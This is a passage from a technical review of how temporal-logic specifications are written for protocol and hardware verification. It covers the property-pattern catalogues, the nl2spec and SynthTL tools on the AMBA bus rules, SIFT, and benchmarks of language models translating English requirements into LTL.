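The idea of reusing expert formulas is much older. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, describe a catalogue in which the user picks a pattern, such as "P never happens" (absence) or "S responds to P" (response), and then a scope, the part of the run where it should hold. For authentication the obvious pattern is precedence, in which P may happen only after S. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a web page that belongs to the catalogue, gives these formulas for it:

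| Scope | S precedes P |
|---|---|
| the whole run | ¬P W S |
| before R | F R → (¬P U (S ∨ R)) |
| after Q | G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ (¬P W S)) |
| between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U (S ∨ R))) |
| after Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W (S ∨ R))) |

The scopes "between Q and R" and "after Q until R" differ only when R never occurs. If Q is *connect* and R is *disconnect*, "after Q until R" still constrains a connection that stays open forever, but "between Q and R" does not. A security rule therefore nearly always needs "after Q until R".

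The complete mail-server rule combines two entries from the catalogue. Precedence over the whole run gives ¬data W login. Absence of *data* after *logout* until *login* gives the missing clause, G((logout ∧ ¬login) → (¬data W login)). An engineer who uses only the precedence entry gets the incomplete draft. Marksteiner and colleagues may have made a similar omission in their passport checks. They also check that no encrypted read succeeds before an encrypted file selection, in order to catch reads of a file that the reader selected without encryption. Their formula is precedence over the whole run, so it constrains nothing after the first encrypted selection.

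Expert formulas can be wrong too. One example is the "after Q" row, with *logout* for Q, *login* for S and *data* for P. The trace { }, {logout}, {data}, {logout}, then { } forever has data after a logout with no login in between, yet it satisfies the formula. The F operator requires only one logout after which no data appears before a login, and the second logout meets this condition because no data follows it. In the page's formula for another pattern, bounded existence, "after Q" means after the first Q. Doing the same here gives ¬Q W (Q ∧ (¬P W S)), which rejects the trace.

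#### How well the patterns fit

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 511 of them (92%) matched a pattern. Response was by far the most common pattern, with 245 specifications. Only 26 were precedence properties, and 25 of those covered the whole run. About 10 specifications were clearly wrong because the formula contradicted its description or made no sense. This count includes only mistakes that a reader could see.

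The survey shows that people often want these patterns, but not that the patterns help them write correct formulas. Dwyer and colleagues believed that they do, but said that a definite answer would require experiments with people. In their own group, the share of specifications that used a scope other than the whole run rose from 5% before the catalogue existed to 33% afterwards. Perhaps a list of scopes reminds people to ask when a rule should apply.

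### What is left for a language model

A fixed template prevents the engineer from dropping the leading G or writing U for W, but the engineer can still swap P and S, choose the wrong scope, or put a lasting condition where the template needs a momentary event. *Events in Property Patterns* (Chechik and Păun, 1999) extended the catalogue to cover events in LTL. Some rules fit no template. SSH, for example, requires that renewing the encryption keys leave the session otherwise unchanged. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues could not write this rule in LTL, which cannot express that two states are equivalent, so they tested it with a separate script.

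A language model could fill in the propositions while the template supplies the operators. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) offers some support for this. On 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote only 49 correct formulas but found 98.5% of the atomic propositions. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), however, the generated formulas were often better than the propositions in them. Many propositions combined several behaviours or followed one requirement's wording too closely to be reused easily. The paper recommends that people define the propositions beforehand or revise them afterwards.

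The two results are compatible because spotting that a requirement mentions a login is easier than defining *login* so that it suits a whole model. Writing a proposition map also requires specifying the exact command and status code, and every event that ends the condition. Neither study tested language models on this task, but it seems a reasonable one for them because each row is small and an engineer can compare it with a sentence in the standard. Marksteiner and colleagues mention checking maps against standards as future work.

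A language model could also help an engineer choose a template by describing each option in plain words. In *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants* (2025), an AI assistant wrote short sentences for special cases of an expert-made pattern. When the prompt also contained the LTL formula, the assistant translated the formula literally instead of following the expert's phrasing. This makes the wording less consistent, but an engineer who wants to know what a formula requires might prefer the literal translation.

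Marksteiner and colleagues are looking into giving the language model a larger role, in which it writes new LTL properties from threat models, the lists of attacks that a system should withstand. These properties could cover rules that their four formulas miss, but the language model could again get the operators wrong.

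## Translating a hardware bus standard: SynthTL

If a language model writes a whole LTL formula, someone still has to check it, and checking a long formula can take as much work as writing one. In 2023 and 2024, overlapping teams centred on Stanford University built two tools that let a person check small pieces instead. nl2spec handles single sentences, and SynthTL handles texts of several hundred words.

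### Correcting phrases in nl2spec

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to translate a sentence into a formula and list sub-translations, which pair phrases from the sentence with pieces of the formula. One pair might match "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user can change, add or delete pairs, and the model then rewrites the formula with the corrected pairs in its prompt. On 36 deliberately difficult sentences from five experts, the tool got 16 right at first and 31 after at most three rounds of editing.

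At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Its author meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b in the same step as a or the next one. The tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Many readers would probably choose G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)), which requires b in both of the next two steps and is stricter than the other two formulas.

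Some ambiguities are harmless. Cosler and colleagues also list "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which a reader can group as (a U b) ∨ G a or as a U (b ∨ G a). Both formulas accept the same traces as a W b.

The pairs in nl2spec need not fit together. The tool mistranslated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), and the fix was to change the translation paired with "b holds as well" to "→ b". Because "→ b" is not a formula on its own, the user depends on the language model to put it in the right place and then has to read the whole result, which is easy for one sentence but not for a formula with hundreds of symbols.

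### How SynthTL builds a formula

Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, replace the loose list with a tree. SynthTL builds it in five steps:

1. The language model picks out phrases in the text and gives each one a symbol, such as A or B.
2. It translates the text into a formula that uses the symbols in place of the phrases.
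3. A person accepts or rejects the split and the formula, and supplies a correct version if the language model offers none.
4. SynthTL treats each phrase as a new text and repeats the first three steps until nothing is left to split.
5. An ordinary program replaces every symbol with the formula for its phrase.

Mendoza and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for AMBA AHB, the chip designer Arm's standard for a bus that connects processors and memory on a chip. On this bus, a master starts reads and writes, a slave responds to them, and an arbiter decides which master may use the bus. Under this rule, when a master is reading and the slave raises the signal HREADY to show that a transfer has finished, "OUT_DATA shall copy the value of HRDATA". HRDATA carries the data from the slave, and the master passes it on through OUT_DATA.

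| Part of the rule | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| C: "HREADY is high" | HREADY |
| D: "read transaction is in progress" | ¬HWRITE ∧ (HTRANS_SEQ ∨ HTRANS_NONSEQ) |
| A: both conditions together | C ∧ D |
| B: "OUT_DATA shall copy the value of HRDATA" | X(OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA) |
| the whole rule | G(A → B) |

HWRITE is high during a write. HTRANS_NONSEQ marks the first transfer in a sequence and HTRANS_SEQ marks the later ones, so D means that a transfer that is not a write is under way. The phrase itself doesn't include this information, so SynthTL adds the design's signal names to the prompt, along with related passages it finds elsewhere in the text.

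Substituting the symbols gives:

G((HREADY ∧ ¬HWRITE ∧ (HTRANS_SEQ ∨ HTRANS_NONSEQ)) → X(OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA))

The language model takes no part in this last step, so it cannot lose a symbol or misplace a bracket there.

#### Where the X comes from

Nothing in the English corresponds to the X. The rule comes from *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010), which gives each rule in English and in a hardware language similar to LTL. Unlike the paper's rules for copying addresses and written data, this one doesn't include the words "in the next cycle", but its formula still refers to the next cycle.

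There are at least three plausible readings. In this example, each data signal is a single bit, condition A is true and HRDATA is 1 at step t, and HRDATA is 0 at step t + 1.

| Reading of "shall copy" | Right side of the arrow | What OUT_DATA must be |
|---|---|---|
| the signals agree now | OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA | 1 at t |
| the signals agree at the next step | X(OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA) | 0 at t + 1 |
| the next output equals the current input | (X OUT_DATA) ↔ HRDATA | 1 at t + 1 |

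Godhal and colleagues chose the middle reading. An engineer thinking of a register, a circuit that stores a value and outputs it one clock tick later, would more likely choose the last. The two readings require opposite outputs on this trace.

### From a few readings to billions of formulas

Mendoza and colleagues give "signal READY holds" as another example. It could mean READY, X READY, G READY or READY ↔ X READY. The last means that the signal keeps its value. If such ambiguity leaves two acceptable formulas at each of 56 nodes, there are 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, ways to build the whole specification.

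If the language model offers D ways to split each text and K formulas for each split, a tree with N nodes has up to about (K × D)ᴺ versions, but the number of pieces the person has to inspect grows only in proportion to K × D × N.

SynthTL then searches the approved versions for one that holds on the design. It builds each tree from the top down. At each stage, it fills the unfinished parts with their weakest approved options and runs the model checker. If this version fails, every stricter version with the same top part would fail too, so SynthTL discards them. It also breaks the remaining formulas into clauses joined by ∧ and checks each shared clause only once. If several formulas hold, SynthTL returns the most restrictive ones.

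In tests on sets of 2,916 to 5,832 candidates, the first shortcut removed 50% to 94% of them. Checking shared clauses only once made model checking 3.4 to 35 times faster. Mendoza and colleagues kept these sets small by limiting the number of options, so the tests do not show how the search would perform on 10¹⁶ candidates.

#### Finding the nodes at fault

If no approved version holds, SynthTL searches for the nodes that may be responsible. It replaces one node with a marker, recomposes the formula and records which clauses contain the marker. The node becomes a suspect if any of those clauses fails on the design. Because correct nodes often share a clause with a faulty one, a stricter filter flags a node only if all its clauses fail.

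Mendoza and colleagues tested this by adding a G, an X or a ¬ at a random node of a correct tree. Without the filter, SynthTL flagged 57% of the nodes on average and always included the altered one. With the filter, it flagged 38.5% and included the altered node in 97% of cases. Even with the filter, the engineer still has to inspect about 20 nodes in a tree of 56.

The test included only alterations that made the formula fail. An alteration that weakened the formula would let it pass, so nothing would trigger SynthTL's search for the error.

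### Three parts of the AMBA bus

The case study covers the rules for the master, the slave and the arbiter. Mendoza and colleagues call the first two the controller and the worker. They ran SynthTL with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In the table, a symbol is an operator or a variable, and the last three rows give the GPT-3.5 figure first.

| | Controller | Worker | Arbiter |
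|---|---|---|---|
| Words of English | 436 | 268 | 643 |
| Symbols in the reference formula | 460 | 351 | 490 |
| Candidate formulas, GPT-3.5 | 7.26 × 10¹⁶ | 3.05 × 10¹⁰ | 9.33 × 10¹⁷ |
| Candidate formulas, GPT-4 | about 83,000 | about 3 million | about 600 million |
| Nodes in the final tree | 56 / 58 | 48 / 47 | 58 / 61 |
| Nodes whose formula needed correction | 18 / 17 | 21 / 16 | 26 / 25 |
| Nodes whose split needed correction | 11 / 12 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 12 |

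All six runs ended with a correct specification. On average, the person corrected the formula at 37.5% of the nodes and the split at 13%. A typical correction was about 3% as long as the full reference formula, but the corrected formulas together were 54% to 63% as long as the reference formula, so the person still wrote a good deal of LTL.

The huge numbers of candidates only partly support Mendoza and colleagues' conclusion that the English is highly ambiguous. The candidates differ as text, but many may mean the same thing, like the two groupings of "until" above. The count also depends heavily on the language model, since GPT-3.5 produced nearly a trillion times as many candidates for the controller as GPT-4 did from the same words.

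#### The comparison with nl2spec

For comparison, Mendoza and colleagues set up an idealised version of nl2spec. They gave the language model correct translations of the smallest phrases and asked it to assemble the full formula. If three tries failed, they joined some of the pieces for it and let it try again, until nothing was left to assemble. The model failed in all six runs.

This shows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not reliably assemble hundreds of symbols at once, even from correct parts. This was a harsh test of nl2spec, which its developers had evaluated on single sentences. The AMBA rules come as numbered lists, so an engineer could have translated them one at a time and joined the results by hand. Newer language models might do better, but a program that substitutes symbols does not make this kind of mistake, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

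#### What the texts and formulas leave out

Godhal and colleagues had written the English texts in order to generate circuits from formulas, rather than taking them straight from Arm's standard. They had left out several optional features, such as transfers that a slave interrupts and resumes later. They had also chosen the rules and named the signals, which is a large part of writing a specification.

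Their formulas are not flawless either. Three signals tell the master how long a transfer should be: LEN1 for a single transfer, LEN4 for a burst of four and LENX for a burst of unspecified length. The English rule says that these signals must not conflict and so cannot be high simultaneously. The formula has three lines, the first of which is

G(LENX → (¬LEN1 ∨ ¬LEN4))

The other two lines swap the signals, but all three lines are equivalent. They forbid only the case where all three signals are high, so they allow a request for both a single transfer and a burst of four. If Mendoza and colleagues carried this rule into LTL unchanged, a translation that correctly forbids any two signals from being high together would not match their reference formula.

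### When the design is wrong

SynthTL uses the design to choose between readings of the text. This helps if the design is correct, but a faulty design may satisfy only the wrong reading.

The mail server from the worked example shows how. Suppose the text says that the server may send data only "after a login", and the reviewer approves both O login and the stricter ¬logout S login for that phrase. On the correct server, both versions of the rule hold, and SynthTL returns the stricter one, which is the intended rule. On the server with the faulty logout, only the version with O login holds, so SynthTL returns that version and reports a pass, even though it is not the intended rule.

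Mendoza and colleagues rely on human approval to prevent this. A person has accepted every node, so they treat any formula built from those nodes as a reasonable reading of the text. If one of these formulas holds, they consider the text, the formula and the design all correct. If none holds, they allow that the design may be faulty or that ambiguity may have misled the reviewer.

This answer is enough only if the reviewer approves a single meaning for each phrase. The search is for cases where the reviewer has approved several. A reviewer can reasonably approve O login as one possible meaning of "after a login", but that doesn't settle which meaning the rule's author intended.

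Approving nodes separately can also produce combinations that nobody considered. In the OUT_DATA rule, the delay could be in the formula for the whole sentence, G(A → X B), or in the formula for B, X(OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA). A reviewer might approve both formulas, as well as the same formulas without the X. One of the four combinations applies X twice and delays the comparison by two steps, which none of the three readings of "shall copy" requires.

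#### What the experiments could not show

None of the experiments tests this danger. Each used a formula in place of the design and treated the traces that the formula accepts as the design's runs. Mendoza and colleagues normally used the hand-written reference formula. In those cases, a candidate held on the design exactly when the reference formula entailed it. No candidate that held could be stricter than the reference, so choosing the most restrictive one was safe.

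A real circuit behaves more specifically than its standard requires. For example, a circuit that always acknowledges a request at the next step satisfies both G(req → X ack) and G(req → F ack). If a reviewer had approved both, SynthTL would return the first, which a slower but equally correct circuit would fail. Godhal and colleagues had generated real circuits from their rules, including a circuit for the master with only 157 gates, so testing on hardware designs seems feasible.

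Mendoza and colleagues made faulty designs by altering the reference formula, and used them only to test whether SynthTL could locate the fault. In those tests, they gave SynthTL one correct formula and no alternatives. They ran the search among alternatives only on correct designs. The reviewer always chose or supplied a correct translation, so the study does not measure how often an engineer would approve a wrong one.

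A small change would make the method safer. When two approved readings of a rule get different verdicts, SynthTL could show the engineer both, with the counterexample for the one that fails. For the mail server, the engineer would see the run "login, logout, data" and could decide whether the rule allows it. SynthTL can already return every formula that holds, but when the verdicts differ, the engineer most needs to see the approved formula that fails.

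### Bus protocols in 2026: SIFT

SIFT, a system from 2026, works from much longer documents and reports failed properties as possible faults in the design. In *LLM-Assisted Analysis of On-Chip Protocol Implementations*, Zonta-Roudes, Hinderling and colleagues applied it to five bus protocols (including AHB) whose specifications run from 28 to 132 pages. When they gave a language model a whole specification and the design's code, it missed properties and invented others, so SIFT first picks out the definitions and requirements in the specification.

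SIFT then records the timing of each requirement in an intermediate form: when something must happen, in what order, and which signals must stay stable. For a rule like the one about OUT_DATA, this step can make the choice of clock cycle explicit before it is written as an X. SIFT uses the design's code only after this step, to find the right signals and write a property that a checker can run. Using the code carries the usual risk of copying its mistakes.

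SIFT links each property to the specification statement it came from, which is enough for an engineer to look up the rule behind a failure. SynthTL's tree gives a finer link, from each phrase to its piece of the formula.

SIFT produced 1,651 properties, of which 501 were unique and 273 were missing from existing commercial or public sets of checks. On ten real designs, 436 properties failed. According to the paper's text, 215 of these violations were new, but its table lists 207 as new and 215 as already known from earlier work. The other 14 belong to a protocol for which the table has no comparison. Some properties could not be tested, often because the design left out an optional feature. The table gives their total as 582, but its rows add up to 602.

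A property can be violated without a fault in the design. In *Stitch*, a study of automatic repairs for bus designs, Zonta-Roudes, Hinderling and Shinde (2026) started with 150 violated properties, 50 of which involved only input signals. A design does not control its inputs, and the checker lets them take any value, so no repair to the design could make those properties hold. The SIFT paper does not give a similar breakdown for its 436 violations.

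Some of these violations are certainly serious. The SIFT team's working attacks on programmable chips leaked data, interfered with a program's execution or blocked service. In *eXpect*, an earlier study of another Arm bus protocol, AXI, Zonta-Roudes, Meza and colleagues (2024) found 135 violations and built seven attacks from a sample of ten.

The link to the source helps most in sorting real faults from false alarms, and language models can do part of this work. *VSpector* (2026), which describes a bug finder for RISC-V processors, has a language model review each suspected violation twice. The model first searches the full specification for an exception or a passage that leaves the behaviour up to the designer. If it finds neither, it goes back to the code to check whether the suspected situation can occur. Both reviews begin with a reported violation, so they cannot catch a property that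 passed because it was too weak.

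## How often language models get LTL right

SynthTL and SIFT both rely on a person to catch wrong formulas. The number of wrong formulas depends on how often a language model translates a single sentence correctly, and published accuracy figures range from 24% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in which sentences were tested and how the translations were scored. People also find the task hard, and their mistakes are a useful place to start because the largest study of language models reuses material that was used to test people.

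### How often people get it right

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another, and a program favoured questions that produced disagreement. The team used the most revealing questions in the other three rounds, with 57 students, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

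When translating English into LTL, both later groups of students got 47% of the answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. All three groups made fewer mistakes when translating LTL formulas into English. The two student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

The table shows five common kinds of mistake in writing formulas, with an example of each and how many of the roughly 400 answers in the three later rounds contained that kind. Some answers contained more than one kind.

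| Mistake | Expected | Written | A trace that shows the difference | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaving out G | G(x → G y) | G(x → y) | accepts {x, y}, then { } forever | 64 |
| leaving out some other constraint | F x ∧ G(x → X G ¬x) | F(x ∧ X G ¬x) | accepts {x}, { }, {x}, then { } forever | 42 |
| adding or swapping an operator | x U y | (G x) U y | rejects {x}, {y}, then { } forever | 25 |
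| attaching a condition to the wrong step | x U (y ∧ F z) | (x U y) ∧ F z | accepts {x, z}, {y}, then { } forever | 17 |
| leaving out F | F x | x | rejects { }, {x}, then { } forever | 13 |

The most common mistake, a missing G, also made data → O login useless on the mail server. The second row covers several kinds of formula that constrain too little. Its example comes from a question about a light that is on in exactly one state. The formula requires only that there be a last "on" state, so the light may flash several times before that. People who write it seem to assume that F picks out the first "on" state. Fifteen students and a few of the researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

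Misunderstandings of U appeared mainly when people read formulas. Half of the 57 students thought x U y could hold even if y never became true, which is what W means. Others thought x had to become false once y became true.

The paper itself contains a slip of this kind, describing G(Red) U ¬Red, a formula several people wrote, as unsatisfiable. U allows its right side to hold immediately, so any run that starts with the red light off satisfies the formula.

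These error rates are a poor standard for judging language models. They come from only five English sentences, which the team chose because they had previously caused people trouble. The participants also worked without a model checker, which might have shown them some of their mistakes.

### Six tasks for seven language models

Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, built 306 test items from Greenman's material and added 141 from textbooks. Each item has an English sentence, a reference formula and a list that assigns a proposition to each phrase. The study, presented at the SecDev security conference in July 2026, covers seven language models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sets them six tasks:

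| Task | Items | Scores, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| find the atomic propositions in a sentence | 144 | 23% to 77% of the expected propositions |
| decide whether a formula is well formed | 299 | 45% to 84% |
| translate English into LTL with future operators | 447 | 15% to 64% |
| decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 306 | 42% to 100% |
| write a trace that satisfies or violates a formula | 306 | 44% to 75% |
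| translate English into LTL with past operators | 294 | 25% to 73% |

The prompts came in three formats. The minimal prompt lists the LTL symbols, and the detailed prompt adds a grammar and definitions. The Python prompt asks for the formula as nested Python objects, so that G(req → F ack) becomes

Always(LImplies(AtomicProposition("req"), Eventually(AtomicProposition("ack"))))

It also contains a program that evaluates such objects on a trace. Because the objects are nested, the language model has to choose exactly what each operator applies to. With each format, Danso and colleagues tried giving the language model no examples, giving it three, and asking it to revise its first answer.

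The model checker NuSMV tested whether each translation and its reference formula entailed each other, so a translation counted as correct only if the two were equivalent.

Two of the tasks matter little in practice, because a parser can check whether a formula is well formed and a short program can evaluate a formula on a trace. The results still give some indication of how well the language models understood LTL. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every trace correctly with the Python prompt, but average accuracy with the minimal prompt was only 61%, where guessing gives about 50%. Formulas with several nested operators, such as X X X X F x, caused most of the errors.

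Danso and colleagues conclude that recognising correct behaviour is easier than writing a formula, because language models scored higher on traces. The comparison is unfair because a model can get a yes-or-no answer right by guessing but has almost no chance of guessing a correct formula.

### What the 24.4% average measures

Across all the language models and prompts, an average of only 24.4% of the translations into future LTL were equivalent to the reference formula. That figure understates how well the models did, because only about half of their outputs counted as valid LTL, and roughly half of those were correct.

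Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced most of the invalid outputs, while GPT-4o produced about 10 per run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three examples and the Python prompt, the detailed results list 269 correct formulas, 145 wrong ones and 456 that NuSMV could not compare with the reference. That makes 870 outputs, nearly twice the number of sentences (447), and the paper does not explain why. Gemini 1.5 Flash also has about twice as many outputs as sentences.

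According to the paper, its accuracy scores exclude unusable outputs. GPT-4o's scores, which were between 49% and 55%, seem to do so. But Claude's 33% in the run above is only possible if most of the unusable outputs count as failures. Without the unusable outputs, Claude's score would be 65%. So a better summary is that the stronger language models in the study got between 40% and 65% of their usable formulas right.

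The best result is also uncertain. It is 72.1% in the summary table, for a Claude model with the Python prompt, but 63.6% in the detailed results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

#### Did Python help?

Danso and colleagues call the improvement from the Python prompt their most notable finding. On average, 46.2% of translations were correct with that prompt, compared with 32.1% with the detailed prompt and 31.9% with the minimal one.

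The Python format probably helps, but much less than these averages suggest, because they cover different language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both scored above 60%, received only the Python prompt, and the three GPT models never received it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were tested with all three formats. Claude's reported scores were 3 to 5 points higher with Python than with the detailed prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's were at most 2 points higher.

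The detailed prompt is supposed to explain the semantics of LTL, but it omits the definition of U. It defines p S q as requiring q at the current step, so on the mail server ¬logout S login would be true only at the moment of login. It also forbids past operators and then lists them as permitted. These errors may partly explain why the extra detail helped so little.

The program in the Python prompt works on finite traces and returns no value for X at the last step. This missing value carries through G, so G(req → X ack) can evaluate to false but never to true. None of the prompts includes W, so a language model has to write "no data before login" as (¬data U login) ∨ G ¬data. Anyone who reuses these prompts for protocol rules should add W and correct the definitions.

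#### Past operators and scope

In the paper's tables, all seven language models had a higher average score on past formulas than on future ones, although its text reports that nearly all of them did better with future operators. GPT-4o, for example, got about 63% of the past formulas right and about 52% of the future ones. The two sets contain different sentences, so these scores don't show that past operators are easier. But they give no reason to avoid past operators in security rules, where they are often the more natural choice.

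According to Danso and colleagues, the language models' main error was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope, as in the fourth row of the table of human mistakes. The models also swapped G and F. They based this on reading the wrong answers and didn't count each type of error. The finding is supported by the drafts matching the reference formulas' propositions 57% of the time but their operators only 37% of the time. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it also penalises correct formulas that use different operators.

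### Sessions and re-authentication

The part of the study closest to protocol work uses 56 security requirements about how long a login lasts, when a session is valid, when a user must authenticate again and what a policy allows. Danso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) for these requirements because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. For comparison, they also gave it 56 of the items based on Greenman's material.

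In half of the runs, the prompt supplied the propositions. In the other half, the language model chose its own, and a person matched them to those in the reference formula before scoring. The table shows the percentage of scored drafts equivalent to the reference formula. The brackets give the counts of correct drafts that fit these percentages.

| Prompt | Security, propositions supplied | Security, own propositions | Comparison, propositions supplied | Comparison, own propositions |
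|---|---|---|---|---|
| three examples | 37.5% (12) | 44.4% (16) | 53.8% (28) | 48.1% (25) |
| no examples | 53.1% (17) | 47.2% (17) | 46.3% (25) | 48.1% (25) |
| self-revision | 59.4% (19) | 40.0% (14) | 50.9% (27) | 49.0% (25) |

The percentages for the security requirements fit a total of 32 scored drafts when the propositions were supplied and 35 or 36 when they weren't, so they are not out of 56. The paper says it excluded drafts that were malformed or used the wrong propositions. It scored between 51 and 54 drafts in the comparison set.

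Danso and colleagues report that security requirements were harder by 3 to 16 points. This holds for some rows of their results, but the language model did better on security requirements with supplied propositions and no examples, or with self-revision. When the model had to choose its own propositions, performance with three examples rose from 37.5% to 44.4%, although they report that it fell with every kind of prompt. Each draft is worth about 3 points and the margin of error on 32 drafts is about 17 points either way, so few of these differences are meaningful.

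The gap is larger if the excluded drafts count as failures. The language model then got 21% to 34% of the security requirements right and 45% to 50% of the comparison items. An engineer would care less about the excluded drafts than about the wrong ones, because a parser rejects malformed formulas and a program can detect unknown propositions. Between 41% and 63% of the scored security drafts were wrong, and their form gave no sign of the error.

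#### How good are the reference formulas?

The security requirements come from a dataset of more than 200,000 items, presented in *VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah, 2026). Each item contains an English requirement, definitions of its propositions and an LTL formula. According to a copy of the dataset's description on AlphaNeural, a program generated the formulas first, and the English was then written to fit them. An engineer working from a standard starts with the English and writes the formula to fit it. In the dataset, the formula therefore counts as correct even where the English would lead most readers to a different one.

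An example from a slide by Quansah and colleagues shows how this can happen. If an outside door opens after 10 p.m., the security lights should turn on at once and stay on until the door closes. The formula is

G((t > 22:00 ∧ door_open) → (lights_on U ¬door_open))

Because of the U, the door must eventually close. If it stays open forever with the lights on, the run violates the formula, even though the lights stayed on as the sentence requires. The formula also applies to a door that opened at nine and is still open at ten. A language model that used W here would arguably have come closer to the sentence's meaning, but NuSMV would mark its draft as wrong. Nobody has measured how many of the 56 security requirements have this problem, so some of the drafts marked wrong may be defensible readings.

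### Too weak more often than too strong

Formulas that are too weak are harder to notice than ones that are too strong, so it matters which kind a language model tends to write. Danso and colleagues report that their language models tended toward over-specification, which makes formulas too strong, but their figures suggest that the models tended to write formulas that are too weak.

A draft is "sound" here if the reference formula entails it. Such a draft accepts every run that the reference accepts, so it is either equivalent or too weak. A draft is "complete" if it entails the reference formula, which makes it either equivalent or too strong. On average, 34.5% of the drafts were sound, 31.5% were complete and 24.4% were both, which means they were equivalent to the reference. About 10% were therefore strictly weaker than the reference, and about 7% were strictly stronger.

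The gap is wider in the comparison set for the security requirements. Depending on the prompt, 17% to 26% of its drafts were too weak but not too strong, and 7% to 13% were too strong but not too weak. Results for the security requirements themselves are less clear. When the propositions were supplied, two of the three prompts produced more drafts that were complete than drafts that were sound.

One table in the paper may be mislabeled. It uses "completeness" to mean that the reference entails the draft, which is the opposite of the definition used elsewhere. If the columns were swapped by accident, the remark about over-specification would be right after all. Checking the raw answers would show whether they were swapped.

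The paper's overall score, F1, overrates drafts that are too weak. It combines the share of equivalent drafts with the share of sound ones, so it gives partial credit to drafts that are too weak but none to those that are too strong. In the comparison set with supplied propositions, self-revision gets a slightly higher F1 than giving the model three examples, even though it produced fewer correct formulas, because more of its drafts were too weak. The share of equivalent drafts is a safer measure for protocol rules.

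### Finding the right names: VLTL-Bench

Danso and colleagues attribute the errors to LTL's operators, but a benchmark from July 2025 points to grounding instead. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, which scores the steps of a translation separately. To translate "drop off the long chair to the loading dock", for example, the translator has to recognise the phrase as one proposition, put a placeholder for it in the formula, and then replace the placeholder with deliver(bench, loading_dock), the name the system uses.

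The benchmark has three settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. With the placeholders already in the sentence, NL2TL, a system built on a small trained language model, wrote every formula correctly in all three settings. GPT-4.1 mini with nl2spec's prompts got 88% to 92% right. The sentences come from only 43 templates, 36 of them based on the nl2spec test set, so a trained system may simply have learned the templates.

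Grounding was much less accurate. In the warehouse, which has 80 kinds of object, the tested GPT models found the correct name for every proposition in only 5% to 13% of sentences. The best results in the other two settings were 69% and 51%.

The paper reports that, for the whole process, the best system got 54% of the formulas right in the rescue setting, 60% with the traffic lights and 46% in the warehouse. The warehouse figure is puzzling because at most 13% of the sentences had all their names right, and a formula with a wrong name should not count as correct.

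The scoring seems to explain this. Eight of the nine reported figures are identical to the results of a different test, and the ninth differs by less than a point. That test only required a formula to accept one example trace and reject another, so a wrong formula can easily pass. On the mail server, for example, ¬data W login correctly accepts "login, data" and rejects "data", but it also accepts "login, logout, data", which it should reject. The figures of 46% to 60% are therefore better read as upper limits.

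*GinSign*, a later paper from the same group (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), shows that grounding can become much easier when the possible names are known. It gives a small trained classifier a list of the actions and objects in the system being specified. The classifier first picks an action, then chooses only among objects of the right type, so it cannot invent a name or make a package the destination of a delivery. With this step, 95.5% of the complete formulas were equivalent to the reference.

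#### Why the studies disagree

The two benchmarks' results differ on which part of the task is hard, largely because of how their designers built them. Danso and colleagues usually supply the propositions, which removes most of the grounding, and they take their sentences from material chosen for its tricky timing. VLTL-Bench uses few sentence patterns and deliberately obscure descriptions, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass.

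Even when Danso's language models chose their own propositions, a person matched those propositions to the reference before scoring. This matching corrects many grounding errors, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a drafted formula would refer to the right variables of a real protocol model.

Protocol standards probably fall between the two benchmarks. They tend to use one name for each message or field, so obscure synonyms are rare. But they leave open other choices that neither benchmark tests, such as exactly which event *ack* stands for.

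### Newer language models on real requirements

The highest scores on realistic sentences come from *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, a study from August 2026. It tested six language models on 15 requirements from seven real software specifications. Each language model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas in total. The prompt contained two examples and left the choice of propositions to the language models.

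| Language model | Correct at the first try | At least one correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% |

The right-hand column is useful only if somebody can tell which of the five formulas is correct, and agreement between the attempts does little to identify it. GPT-5.2 had the best score on the first try but repeated a formula least often, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

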